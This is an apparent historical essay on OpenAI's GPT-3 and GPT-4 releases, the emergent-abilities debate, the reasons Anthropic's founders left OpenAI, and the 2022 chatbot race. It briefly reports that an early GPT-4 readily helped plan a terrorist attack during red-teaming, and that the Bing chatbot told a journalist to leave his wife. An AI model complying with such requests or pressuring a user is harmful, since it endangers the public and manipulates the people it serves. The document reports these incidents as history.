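OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown and colleagues. Its best-known ability was to pick up a task from a few examples typed into the prompt, without any change to its parameters. After seeing some solved sums, for instance, it got every two-digit addition in the test right, along with 80% of the three-digit additions and about 25% of the four-digit ones. The next largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit sums right.

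The team checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers to arithmetic problems. Of 2,000 three-digit additions, they found only 17 in the training text. They also asked people to distinguish short news articles written by GPT-3 from real ones. The readers were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers had trained GPT-3 in eight sizes to test whether learning from examples improved with scale, so they had at least considered the possibility. Its ability to write computer code was probably more of a surprise. Mark Chen and colleagues later wrote in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions, which was "exciting because GPT-3 was not explicitly trained for code generation". They then trained a new model on a huge collection of code and wrote a long analysis of the possible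 hazards, from insecure code to lost jobs. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, built a commercial programming assistant on the model. This is the clearest case in the period of developers finding an ability they had not aimed for, and it became a product within about a year.

OpenAI never published GPT-3's parameters. Instead, from June 2020, it let approved customers send text to the model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said this would pay for research, that few customers could run so large a model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused it. These reasons were all true, so the arrangement is poor evidence of whether caution or commerce drove the decision. A careful nonprofit and a greedy start-up could both have wanted it. One of the quarrels before Amodei's departure was over whether to sell the model at all.

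In public, Altman tried to calm people down. In July 2020 he wrote that the hype about GPT-3 was "way too much" and that the model still made very silly mistakes. He was right, and chief executives rarely say such things about their own products. But he was also answering people who thought the model was too good, and his answer gave them no reason to ask him to stop.

### GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, it brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. One tester was Nathan Labenz, who had stepped back from running his video company, Waymark, to study AI full time.

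Labenz says that the version of GPT-4 he first saw would readily help with anything, from diagnosing a skin condition to planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI later gave him a version labelled "Safety", which he found almost as compliant. He thought this might be negligent. He went to a member of OpenAI's board and urged the directors to try the model themselves. By his account, the company then dropped him from the project for talking about it to outsiders.

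Labenz later changed his mind. As more became public, he concluded that OpenAI had been doing much more safety work than it had let him see, and that releasing GPT-4 when it did was probably for the best. OpenAI reported that the finished model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content. Labenz told the story in late 2023, just after the board had dismissed and reinstated Altman, and he clearly meant it as background to that dispute. I find him a fairly convincing witness, partly because he ended up more favourable to the company than his story required. But he could still see only a small part of the work, so we can't tell from his alarm or his later reassurance whether the testing was good enough. He still thought that control was improving more slowly than capability, and that OpenAI should reconsider whether to aim for AGI at all.

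OpenAI held back GPT-4, the best language model in the world, for seven months, even after ChatGPT had made the company famous. It had never before given up so much for the sake of caution. The first of two complications is that Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, five weeks before the official release. Within days the chatbot had told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft quickly limited conversations to five exchanges, but began relaxing the limit the following week.

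The other complication is in OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-4, which reports that the company asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between labs. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI did neither, but it deserves some credit for asking the question and publishing the answer.

OpenAI also became much more secretive. In its technical report on GPT-4, it gave no figures for the model's size, training data or computing power, citing both competition and safety. When The Verge asked Sutskever about this, he said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Whatever part of the secrecy was meant to keep rivals from copying the work is not evidence of growing caution.

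### Why a warning rarely stopped anyone

A surprising result meant that the builders understood their models less well than they had thought, but also that their method worked better than they had expected. The second point usually had more influence on what they trained next.

Carrying on doesn't make the developers hypocrites, because anyone who believes in pre-emption should do the same. If a lab's own model is suddenly better than expected, its rivals' models may be too, and there is less time left than the lab believed. Someone driven by curiosity would also carry on, to see what the next model can do, and someone driven by money would want to sell it. Labenz, who had been frightened by GPT-4, said he found it easy to sympathise with developers who thought it was too incredible not to build. So we can't learn much about OpenAI's motives from its decision to carry on.

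Restraint is more informative when it puts a lab at a disadvantage, and there are a few examples. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. It says it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI then captured the market, and Claude did not come out until March 2023. The explanation is Anthropic's own, but the delay did cost it business, and I can't see how that served the company's financial interest. DeepMind also waited about a year to publish Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, though it's less clear whether caution was the reason.

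Another apparent exception came in April 2023, after thousands of people had signed an open letter asking labs to pause. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. By November he was telling the Financial Times that work on it was under way. OpenAI may have paused for safety, but it had just finished an enormous project and would probably have needed a few months before the next one anyway.

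In each case, the lab delayed a release or a project. Between 2017 and 2023, none of these labs announced that a model had been so surprising that it would not build a larger one.

### Are the surprises real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper listed dozens of tasks, including arithmetic, on which models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Some researchers think that such sudden new abilities are mostly an illusion.

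Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how the task is scored. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$.

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
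| 40% | 1% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, but someone who looks only at the right-hand column will see two models that can't add, followed by one that apparently can. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both of which give no credit for a near miss. When they scored the same models on a more gradual scale, most of the sudden jumps became steady improvements.

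I think they are right about the curves, but their argument is less reassuring than it may seem. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong. If a task is dangerous only when a model completes every step, the right-hand column is the one that matters, and it does jump. A smooth measure also helps with forecasting only if someone has picked it in advance. The dispute isn't over, since Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some abilities stay at the level of guessing until a model's average error falls below a threshold, even with more gradual scoring.

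OpenAI could do some forecasting of this kind by 2023. It predicted GPT-4's final error from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its success on a set of programming problems from models that had used at most a thousandth. It still couldn't predict most other abilities. Altman told the Financial Times that predicting what GPT-5 could do was a "fun little guessing game". If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a lab that had measured partial success on more tasks would have had fewer surprises, so the builders' ignorance was partly their own choice.

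Retelling makes the jumps in capability look even sharper. The most famous piece of GPT-2's writing, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, was the best of ten attempts. OpenAI said so next to the text, but people tend to leave that out when they retell the story. The company also announced that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez showed in 2024 that this figure seemed to come from a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it once. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers, which is still remarkable for a program that nobody had specifically trained to be a lawyer.

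Hindsight can also lead people to understate their surprise. A researcher who was astonished by GPT-3 may now remember expecting it. A writer who interviews him will hear too little surprise and may then add too much to make the scene more dramatic. Papers and posts from the time are a better guide. They show that researchers had expected bigger models to be better but were often surprised by particular results.

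## Principle or rivalry: why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3 and left OpenAI seven months after the company announced it, along with several colleagues who had worked on it. The group says it left over safety. Critics suspect that they cited safety to make a power struggle look respectable, because they went straight on to build large models of their own.

OpenAI gave no reason for Amodei's departure in its announcement of 29 December 2020. The company thanked him, wrote that he had always shared its goal of responsible AI, and said the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research".

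Roose's excerpt, in 龙's retelling, describes exit talks that the participants called "the divorce". The leavers got a few weeks to recruit colleagues, after which they could not poach anyone for a year. They could take some internal research documents, and both sides promised not to disparage each other in public. A founder who said nothing against Altman in 2021 was keeping that promise, so the accusations that surfaced years later were not necessarily afterthoughts.

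### The founders in their own words

By 2025 Amodei was speaking more freely. He told Big Technology (2025) that a company's leaders "have to be trustworthy people", and that anyone working for an insincere leader is "just contributing to something bad". He complained about the decisions he did not control, such as when to release a model, whom to hire or fire and how OpenAI presented itself. He did not say that OpenAI had trained its models recklessly, which would have been awkward because his own GPT-3 project had used 50 to 60% of the company's computing power. Clark said the group had spent half its time working and the other half trying to convince colleagues of its views.

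In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei had already rejected two popular explanations, that the group left because of the Microsoft deal and that it left because it disliked commercialisation. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He objected to how OpenAI did these things, and thought it more productive to leave with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

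Journalists usually say Amodei left OpenAI over commercialisation. The Indian Express' *For OpenAI and Anthropic, the competition is deeply personal* says he left because he thought Altman was commercialising the technology too quickly, and 龙 also says he resented the decision to commercialise. Amodei denies this, which is convenient for him because he now sells AI models. But by denying it he also gives up the more flattering story, in which a scientist leaves because his colleagues care more about sales, and his denial fits what he was doing in 2020.

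In Amodei's account, the safety reason for leaving rests on a judgement of Altman's character. If the head of a lab will one day decide whether to release a system that could kill people, even his small lies matter to safety. This makes principle and grievance very hard to separate, because Amodei could also treat each time he felt personally misled as evidence that Altman was unfit to control AGI.

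### Housemates

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reconstructed the quarrel for The Wall Street Journal in March 2026, in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Their account starts in early 2016, in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco. Amodei lived there with his sister Daniela, who worked at the payments company Stripe, and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Brockman knew Daniela from Stripe and often visited.

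Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky once argued about who should be told how fast AI was advancing. Brockman thought its makers owed a warning to all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that the other two did not want the public to know. This was a disagreement of principle, and Amodei, who later became one of the most outspoken public commentators on AI's effects, favored more secrecy.

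When Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it confirmed in a disclosure that he lived with Amodei and was engaged to Daniela. The grant also put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board, so Amodei's brother-in-law was already a director by the time Amodei was demanding to report directly to the board.

Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and at first worked late into the night with Brockman. The next year Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee's contributions, and 10 to 20% of the 60 staff lost their jobs. Amodei thought the firings needlessly cruel. When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman agreed, but he also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei understandably felt cheated when he learned this, although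 Altman could strictly keep both promises, since the power to fire a chief executive isn't the same as running the company.

The next fight was over the language models. After Alec Radford's work on the first GPT, Brockman wanted to join the project, and Amodei, then research director, was determined to keep him out. Daniela, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman in. At a staff meeting, Amodei listed his reasons, including that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, and Radford was mortified. Hagey and Jin mention no safety reason for keeping Brockman out. This episode is the best evidence for rivalry in their account, because the dispute was over control of the company's most promising research.

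Amodei also wanted credit. He told people that Altman played down his role, and it annoyed him to hear Brockman discuss OpenAI's charter on a podcast when Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a slide, and Amodei found out it was for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had invited him to. When Altman made Amodei vice president of research in November 2019, Altman told the board by email that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei had in turn agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

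The truce lasted a few months. Altman called the siblings into a room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad reports about him. He said another executive had told him this. Daniela fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said so. In March 2020 he asked the company's leaders to review one another, and Brockman's review accused Daniela of using bureaucracy to get her way. She rebutted it point by point.

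Amodei could be a difficult colleague too. According to APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), people who worked with him told The New York Times that he was energetic and extremely stubborn, and that after an argument he sometimes retreated to the office library and watched YouTube to calm down. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei tended to announce that something was the morally right thing to do, which worked as a shortcut to winning any argument. Staff outside the safety group found this infuriating, and would have whether or not he was right about the risk.

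### The customer list and the Microsoft clause

Roose puts more weight on broken trust. During the private test of GPT-3 in 2020, Amodei asked Altman which customers had permission to use the model. Altman sent him a list, but Amodei later said he had found a longer one that Altman had never mentioned. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese report on the same excerpt, explains that Amodei suspected management of bypassing its own review process to speed up sales.

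The same year, Altman proposed giving early access to GPT-3 to the rapper Kanye West, who had recently posted a video that seemed to show him urinating on a Grammy award. Clark, as head of policy, blocked the idea. Both disputes were over who could have GPT-3 and who got to decide, not whether to sell it at all. This is consistent with what Amodei told Fridman.

The argument over Microsoft was more serious because it concerned the charter's promise to help a safer project that was close to AGI. The most likely way to do that was to let the other project acquire OpenAI, so Amodei wanted the 2019 investment contract to deny Microsoft any veto over an acquisition. Microsoft had every reason to refuse an acquisition, and with a veto it could have made the promise worthless.

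龙 writes that Altman reported that Microsoft would not accept the term, and that Amodei came to believe Altman had either given in to close the deal or never asked, and had then lied about it. In 量子位's version, Altman promised to deal with the matter but left it out of the contract and let Amodei think he had raised it. Altman says he does not remember the dispute.

Hao makes a related charge in a much-quoted passage of *Empire of AI*. She writes that soon after the deal, several members of Amodei's group were stunned by how much technology Altman had promised Microsoft, and that the terms did not match what they had understood from him. They feared such commitments would make it harder to hold back a model that turned out to be dangerous.

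The idea of selling AGI to governments came earlier, in late 2017. Amodei had hired a policy adviser to work out how OpenAI could help prevent an arms race. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* names the adviser as Page Hedley. Hedley proposed that OpenAI coordinate the AI companies and eventually bring in the US government. Brockman heard the presentation and saw a way to raise money.

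Hagey and Jin write that he proposed selling to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, to avoid upsetting the balance between them. He and Sutskever reasoned, in Roose's account, that governments would eventually take AGI away from any private company, so OpenAI might as well be paid for it. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting. His December 2017 email also warned of human-rights abuses and of damage to OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

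| Disputed point | Amodei's side | OpenAI's side | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling AGI to governments | Brockman wanted rival powers to pay for it | It briefly considered an international project, never a sale | Roose, Hagey and Jin, Farrow and Marantz |
| The terms with Microsoft | Altman misled colleagues about what he had asked for and promised | Altman does not remember the dispute over the veto | Roose and, on the wider promises, Hao |
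| The release of GPT-3 | Altman hid some of the approved customers | Its release decisions are now standard in the industry, Anthropic included | Roose, Big Technology |
| Honesty towards staff | Altman made conflicting promises and invented a source for an accusation | Altman denied at the time having named a source | Hagey and Jin |
| Brockman's role | Radford did not want to work with him, and neither did Amodei | Brockman wanted to contribute, and thought Daniela abused her power | Hagey and Jin |
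| Recognition | Altman and Brockman took too much of the credit | Altman promised equal publicity in 2019 | Hagey and Jin |

### Counting the witnesses

Most articles about the split draw on a few investigations. 龙 and 量子位 both retell Roose. The Decoder summarises Hagey and adds that she also found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation. PC Gamer and Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* took their accounts of the government plan from Farrow and Marantz. Six accounts of the plan therefore trace back to three investigations.

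Retelling also introduces mistakes. From the same excerpt, 龙 credits Daniela Amodei with describing Anthropic's growth as a "success disaster", while 量子位 credits Clark, so at least one of them is wrong. They also differ on what Altman said about the Microsoft clause, so neither can be trusted for his exact wording.

The investigations may rely on Amodei's own records. 龙 reports that he began writing down the occasions on which he thought Altman had misled him. Farrow and Marantz obtained more than 200 pages of his private documents, headed "My Experience with OpenAI", according to the newsletter *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, which wrongly calls him chief research officer instead of vice president of research. Znews reports that in 2020 Amodei also met colleagues one by one to tell them about the government plan, the Microsoft talks and other deceptions. If those colleagues later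 spoke to Roose or Hao, they may partly have been repeating what he had told them. Even Hedley, the best-placed witness to the start of the government plan, was someone Amodei had hired.

Amodei wrote the notes that predate his resignation before Anthropic had a brand to protect, so he did not invent the complaint about honesty to sell Claude. The notes are weaker evidence of what Altman did, because someone who keeps a file on his boss's lies is already building a case and will probably leave out the times his boss kept his word.

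The charge of dishonesty has support from outside Amodei's circle. Sutskever, who had been on the other side of the quarrel over governments, wrote his own memos about Altman in 2023. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of both men's memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The Decoder notes, however, that an internal investigation cleared Altman after he returned.

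Hagey and Jin's account is the least dependent on Amodei. They interviewed people at both companies, and describe both how Amodei felt about the firings and what Brockman privately concluded from a conversation in 2016. They also report the most about credit and jealousy, which a writer who relied mainly on Amodei's allies would probably have heard less about.

### How both can be causes

Suppose staying at OpenAI was worth 10 to Amodei, and he would resign once his reasons for leaving added up to more than that. If his doubts about safety counted for 7 and his grievances for 5, he left because of both, since removing either would have kept him there. If his doubts alone counted for 12, he would have left even without the grievances, which affected only how he felt about leaving.

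The documents suggest that his doubts had a good deal to do with his leaving. He objected to the government plan by email three years before he left. In 2019 he wrote to colleagues that commercial pressure would probably override OpenAI's progress on safety, according to 量子位. He also thought of moving to DeepMind, whose safety research he admired. There he would have been one senior researcher among many under Hassabis, a strange choice for someone who mainly wanted power or recognition, though it would have got him away from Brockman. Jared Kaplan, the physicist behind the scaling measurements, asked why they shouldn't start their own company.

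Kaplan's part in this matters because seven people founded Anthropic, and Amodei's anger about the Obama meeting can't explain why Kaplan, Clark or the researcher Chris Olah resigned. They must have had their own reasons, and one they shared was distrust of OpenAI's leaders on safety. Another was friendship within the group, which colleagues called "the pandas" after Amodei's favourite animal. People often follow a manager they admire to a new company without sharing all his beliefs.

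Accounts of the last negotiation differ on what Amodei wanted. Roose reports that he demanded that the safety team have a veto over new products. Hagey and Jin report that when Altman came to his house to ask him to stay, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman. When Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, they read out a line from his memo saying that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

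All of these may have been on the same list. A veto for a team that Amodei led would have made the company more careful, if his judgement was good, and also made him one of the most powerful people in it. Some OpenAI staff thought he was using safety to take control. The demands are consistent with that, and also with his believing that the people in control were dishonest. Roose adds that Amodei expected a refusal and hoped to force a compromise, so the demands are a poor guide to what he would have accepted.

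### From a lab of fifty to the stock market

Anthropic has done most of the things that would suggest either principle or rivalry drove the split. Principle should have led the company to limit its investors' power, accept restraints on its own leaders and give up money when safety required it, while rivalry should have led it to compete for OpenAI's customers, researchers and prestige even where this did nothing for safety.

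According to Roose, Amodei's 2021 founding vision for Anthropic described a lab of about 50 people and estimated that AGI would cost around $10 billion to build. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because they imply $200 million per employee. Anthropic's first funding round, announced in May 2021, raised $124 million, little more than 1% of the estimate. The lab would have to either leave building AGI to others or find investors who expected a return.

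Amodei had never ruled out commerce. In his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and prepare for AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal company was 75% public good and 25% market. In the May 2021 announcement he said that Anthropic would build more capable and reliable systems and then deploy them, but expected to concentrate on research at first. Its turn to commerce therefore departed from the company's planned scale and balance more than from any promise not to sell products.

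Anthropic still grew enormously. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and one of Anthropic's first investors, told Big Technology that Amodei "promised to lead a very small company". Anthropic had tried to stay below 150 employees until its public chatbot became popular in the summer of 2023. Its revenue rose from zero to $100 million that year, to $1 billion in 2024 and to an annual rate of about $4.5 billion by July 2025. In May 2026 investors valued it above OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation*.

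Anthropic has limited its investors' power roughly as Amodei had wanted the Microsoft contract to do. It took $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google without giving either a seat on its board. It gave Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, only non-voting shares because Amodei had seen warning signs. But Anthropic became less strict about its choice of investors as it needed more money. In a 2025 Slack message obtained by Wired, Amodei explained to staff why the company might take money from Gulf states, saying that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

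OpenAI has used this record against Amodei. Its spokesperson told Big Technology that its decisions on "partnerships, model releases, and funding" had become standard across the industry, including at Anthropic. That is a strong response to the view that Amodei left because OpenAI took a large company's money and sold its models, but a weaker one to his own account, that the problem was dishonesty about the terms. The spokesperson did not address that account.

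Amodei defends the growth with Anthropic's usual argument about setting an example for its rivals. He calls this a "race to the top" in which "it doesn't matter who wins". He also argues that business customers give Anthropic a good reason to improve its models, because a drug company will pay for better biochemistry, while an ordinary chatbot user won't notice it. Amodei, whose father died in 2006 of an illness that became 95% curable within four years, objects to being called a "doomer". He told Big Technology that he warns about risks "so that we don't have to slow down".

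That last remark casts doubt on the idea that the founders left because OpenAI was going too fast. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has a different complaint. He says Amodei believes AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie". His objection is fair, since he has never said it, though Nvidia and Anthropic were also fighting over whether Nvidia could sell its chips to China. According to 龙, people inside OpenAI describe the Amodeis as power-hungry and accuse them of speeding up the race they warn about.

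### The feud in public

The grievance has lasted. In internal messages, Amodei called Altman and OpenAI "evil". During OpenAI's leadership crisis in 2023, an Anthropic communications executive asked him to delete the remark in case it leaked. More recently, he compared the lawsuit between Musk and Altman to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. In February 2026, when India's prime minister asked the AI leaders on a stage in New Delhi to join hands, Altman and Amodei touched elbows instead.

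That month Anthropic also spent millions of dollars on Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, with headlines such as "Betrayal" and "Treachery" (Fortune, 2026). Ads in a chatbot are annoying but have very little to do with human extinction, so the old rivalry with OpenAI explains the campaign better than principle does. Hagey and Jin report that people inside Anthropic call this strategy the "healthy alternative".

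Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon a few weeks later is better evidence of principle. The company refused the military's terms for using its models. The government then declared it a "supply chain risk" and barred it from Pentagon business, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, and Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's account of the deal was "safety theater" and "straight up lies", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's phone app then rose to first place in Apple's App Store. The refusal may therefore have earned back some of the money it cost Anthropic, but the company could hardly have counted on that at the time.

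By June the two companies were arguing about accounting. Anthropic counts everything its customers pay as revenue, including the part it passes on to Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what is left after it has paid Microsoft. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic's method overstated its revenue by billions, according to *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that it follows established practice. Each company wanted to list on the stock market first, and executives on each side pressed their banks for news of the other's plans.

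Amodei has not given anyone at Anthropic quite the power he had demanded at OpenAI. A trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose a majority of its directors, and the directors can dismiss him. But the October 2024 version of Anthropic's rules for releasing models left the final decision to Amodei, as chief executive, and Kaplan, as "responsible scaling officer".

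## Would others have built it anyway?

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, but kept it private. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, rushing it out partly because of a rumour about Claude. People who believe in pre-emption can take the release as proof that holding back achieves little, because somebody else goes ahead, but the rush also suggests that labs founded for safety made each other hurry.

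In 2015 Altman thought others would almost certainly build AGI if he didn't. Even a modest chance that he was wrong could cancel the benefit of a careful lab. He could only guess at that chance, but there is now a fair amount of evidence about what his rivals had built and how far behind they were.

### Testing a might-have-been

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Historians can't rerun events, so they imagine as small a change as possible and ask what the other people involved were already in a position to do. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out rules for this in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). By their standards, it is reasonable to ask what would have happened if OpenAI had waited until March 2023, because people at OpenAI considered doing that. Asking what would have happened if nobody had wanted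 AGI changes so much that any answer is a guess.

To judge whether others would have made an invention anyway, historians look for people who had the means, the method and the will, and estimate how many months or years behind the inventor they were. "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Such a list is persuasive because the inventors worked independently. A rival who starts only after seeing the first inventor succeed shows that copying is possible, but might never have begun on his own. Many of the companies that people cite as proof that AI was inevitable were reacting to OpenAI.

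### The chatbots of 2022

Several companies had the means to build something like ChatGPT, and most of them already had.

| Developer and chatbot | Built or announced by | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Google, LaMDA | May 2021 | March 2023, as Bard, after a restricted demonstration |
| Anthropic, Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023 |
| Meta, BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | August 2022 |
| DeepMind, Sparrow | September 2022 | Never |
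| Character.AI | September 2022 | September 2022 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | November 2022 | 30 November 2022 |

The method was no secret either. Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017. The other main ingredient was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that this model rates highly. OpenAI described how to do this with a large language model in early 2022, and that April Anthropic published a long paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant in the same way. Anthropic withheld its chatbot, but competitors could learn from the paper roughly how to make one.

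Most of them lacked the will. Google's LaMDA had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1.56 trillion words, according to AIwire (2023). It was fluent enough to convince one Google engineer that it was sentient. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that LaMDA was in effect an early ChatGPT. He said that Google had no version fully trained on human feedback, and that the version he saw was too toxic to release. He added that because Google was known for the quality of its search results, it probably had a higher bar than other companies for what it would release.

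Pichai was looking back after Google had recovered, but he had said much the same at the time. At a staff meeting in December 2022, he and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told employees that Google had similar capabilities but more to lose if a chatbot got things wrong (BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*). They said Google had to move "conservatively" because of "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Search Engine Land, discussing a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds the commercial worry that a program that condensed many websites into one paragraph would take readers away from publishers, with whom Google was already feuding.

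None of these reasons concerns extinction, and Google was still training larger models. It was cautious mostly because it had a profitable business to protect. Even so, it was Google that held its chatbot back in 2022, although its recklessness had been the reason for founding OpenAI.

Some of Google's researchers did not share this caution. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA, left in 2021 after the company refused to release their chatbot. They founded Character.AI, which released a chatbot to the public about eleven weeks before ChatGPT.

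### Two weeks in November

The fullest account of OpenAI's decision is a June 2026 Reuters article, which Inside Retail republished. Some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant", while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. OpenAI officials considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. But in mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. Four people described these events, and one recalled the instruction as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

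Mallaby tells a similar story in *The Infinity Machine*. The LessWrong review summarises his account as a hasty release prompted by a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch Claude. Claude did exist, so the rumour was wrong only about the timing.

OpenAI's president, Brockman, gave a different impression soon after the launch, in an interview for a February 2023 Forbes article quoted in Willison (2025). According to the article, OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn to work on tools for particular fields. It revived the chatbot in November because those tools had not caught on inside the company and products such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI. The quoted passage does not mention Anthropic.

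Both accounts could be true, since a company may revive a project for one reason and hurry it for another. Brockman had good reason not to credit a competitor, and Reuters' sources in 2026 might have interpreted the events of 2022 in light of a later feud. But Roose had already reported in February 2023, when the feud was much less public, that OpenAI's executives feared rival companies would upstage them with their own chatbots. In his column, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, he also wrote that they hoped an early release would bring in feedback for the next model. Fear of being second was therefore probably the main reason for the timing, though not the only reason for the launch.

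Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. The day before the launch, Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). Some employees bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The Atlantic article that Willison (2023) quotes says ChatGPT had a million users within five days. It also reports that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.

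OpenAI got ChatGPT out in two weeks because it saw it as a small "research preview" of an older model. Those low expectations count against the idea that OpenAI's leaders deliberately started a race for the consumer market. They also mean nobody had seriously considered what would happen if the product succeeded. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* recounts, from a later Atlantic article, that some staff were nervous the company was rushing out something unfinished.

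### Google changes its mind

Google's caution lasted about two months. After the reported "code red", Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot based on a small version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The next day Microsoft launched its new Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "the race starts today", according to Pollack Media. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. It still opened Bard to users in America and Britain on 21 March.

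DeepMind shelved Sparrow and merged with Google's other main AI group that April. Hassabis told Mallaby that the company now had to move "from science to engineering, from research to products", and that this was difficult. By the time Google launched its Gemini models in December, he was enjoying it more. "I feel like we are on the battlefield now," he said, in a passage that the newsletter AI Book Review quotes.

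Google's quick response to ChatGPT shows that the company already had the resources and the method to build a chatbot. But it might not have launched one in early 2023 without ChatGPT, because in December 2022 Pichai and Dean were still explaining to their staff why it shouldn't.

### Eventually

The evidence is strongest for the claim that somebody would have built systems like these eventually. Google announced its Meena chatbot in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, so its researchers were pursuing the idea without OpenAI's example. Within about two years of GPT-3, Huawei in China, Naver in South Korea, Meta and a volunteer project using a French public supercomputer had all trained models of roughly its size or larger. These teams used an approach that OpenAI had published, but there were so many of them that it is hard to believe only one company could have found it.

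If OpenAI had never been founded, its researchers would still have existed. Pichai pointed out that Hassabis, Dean, Sutskever and Amodei had all been at Google at one time. Without OpenAI, Sutskever might have stayed there and argued for bigger models.

Altman's 2015 claim was about AGI, though, and chatbots are only indirect evidence for it. They show that several companies would have followed the method the labs now use, but not that all of these companies would have kept spending until it produced AGI, especially if they hadn't feared a competitor.

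### As soon

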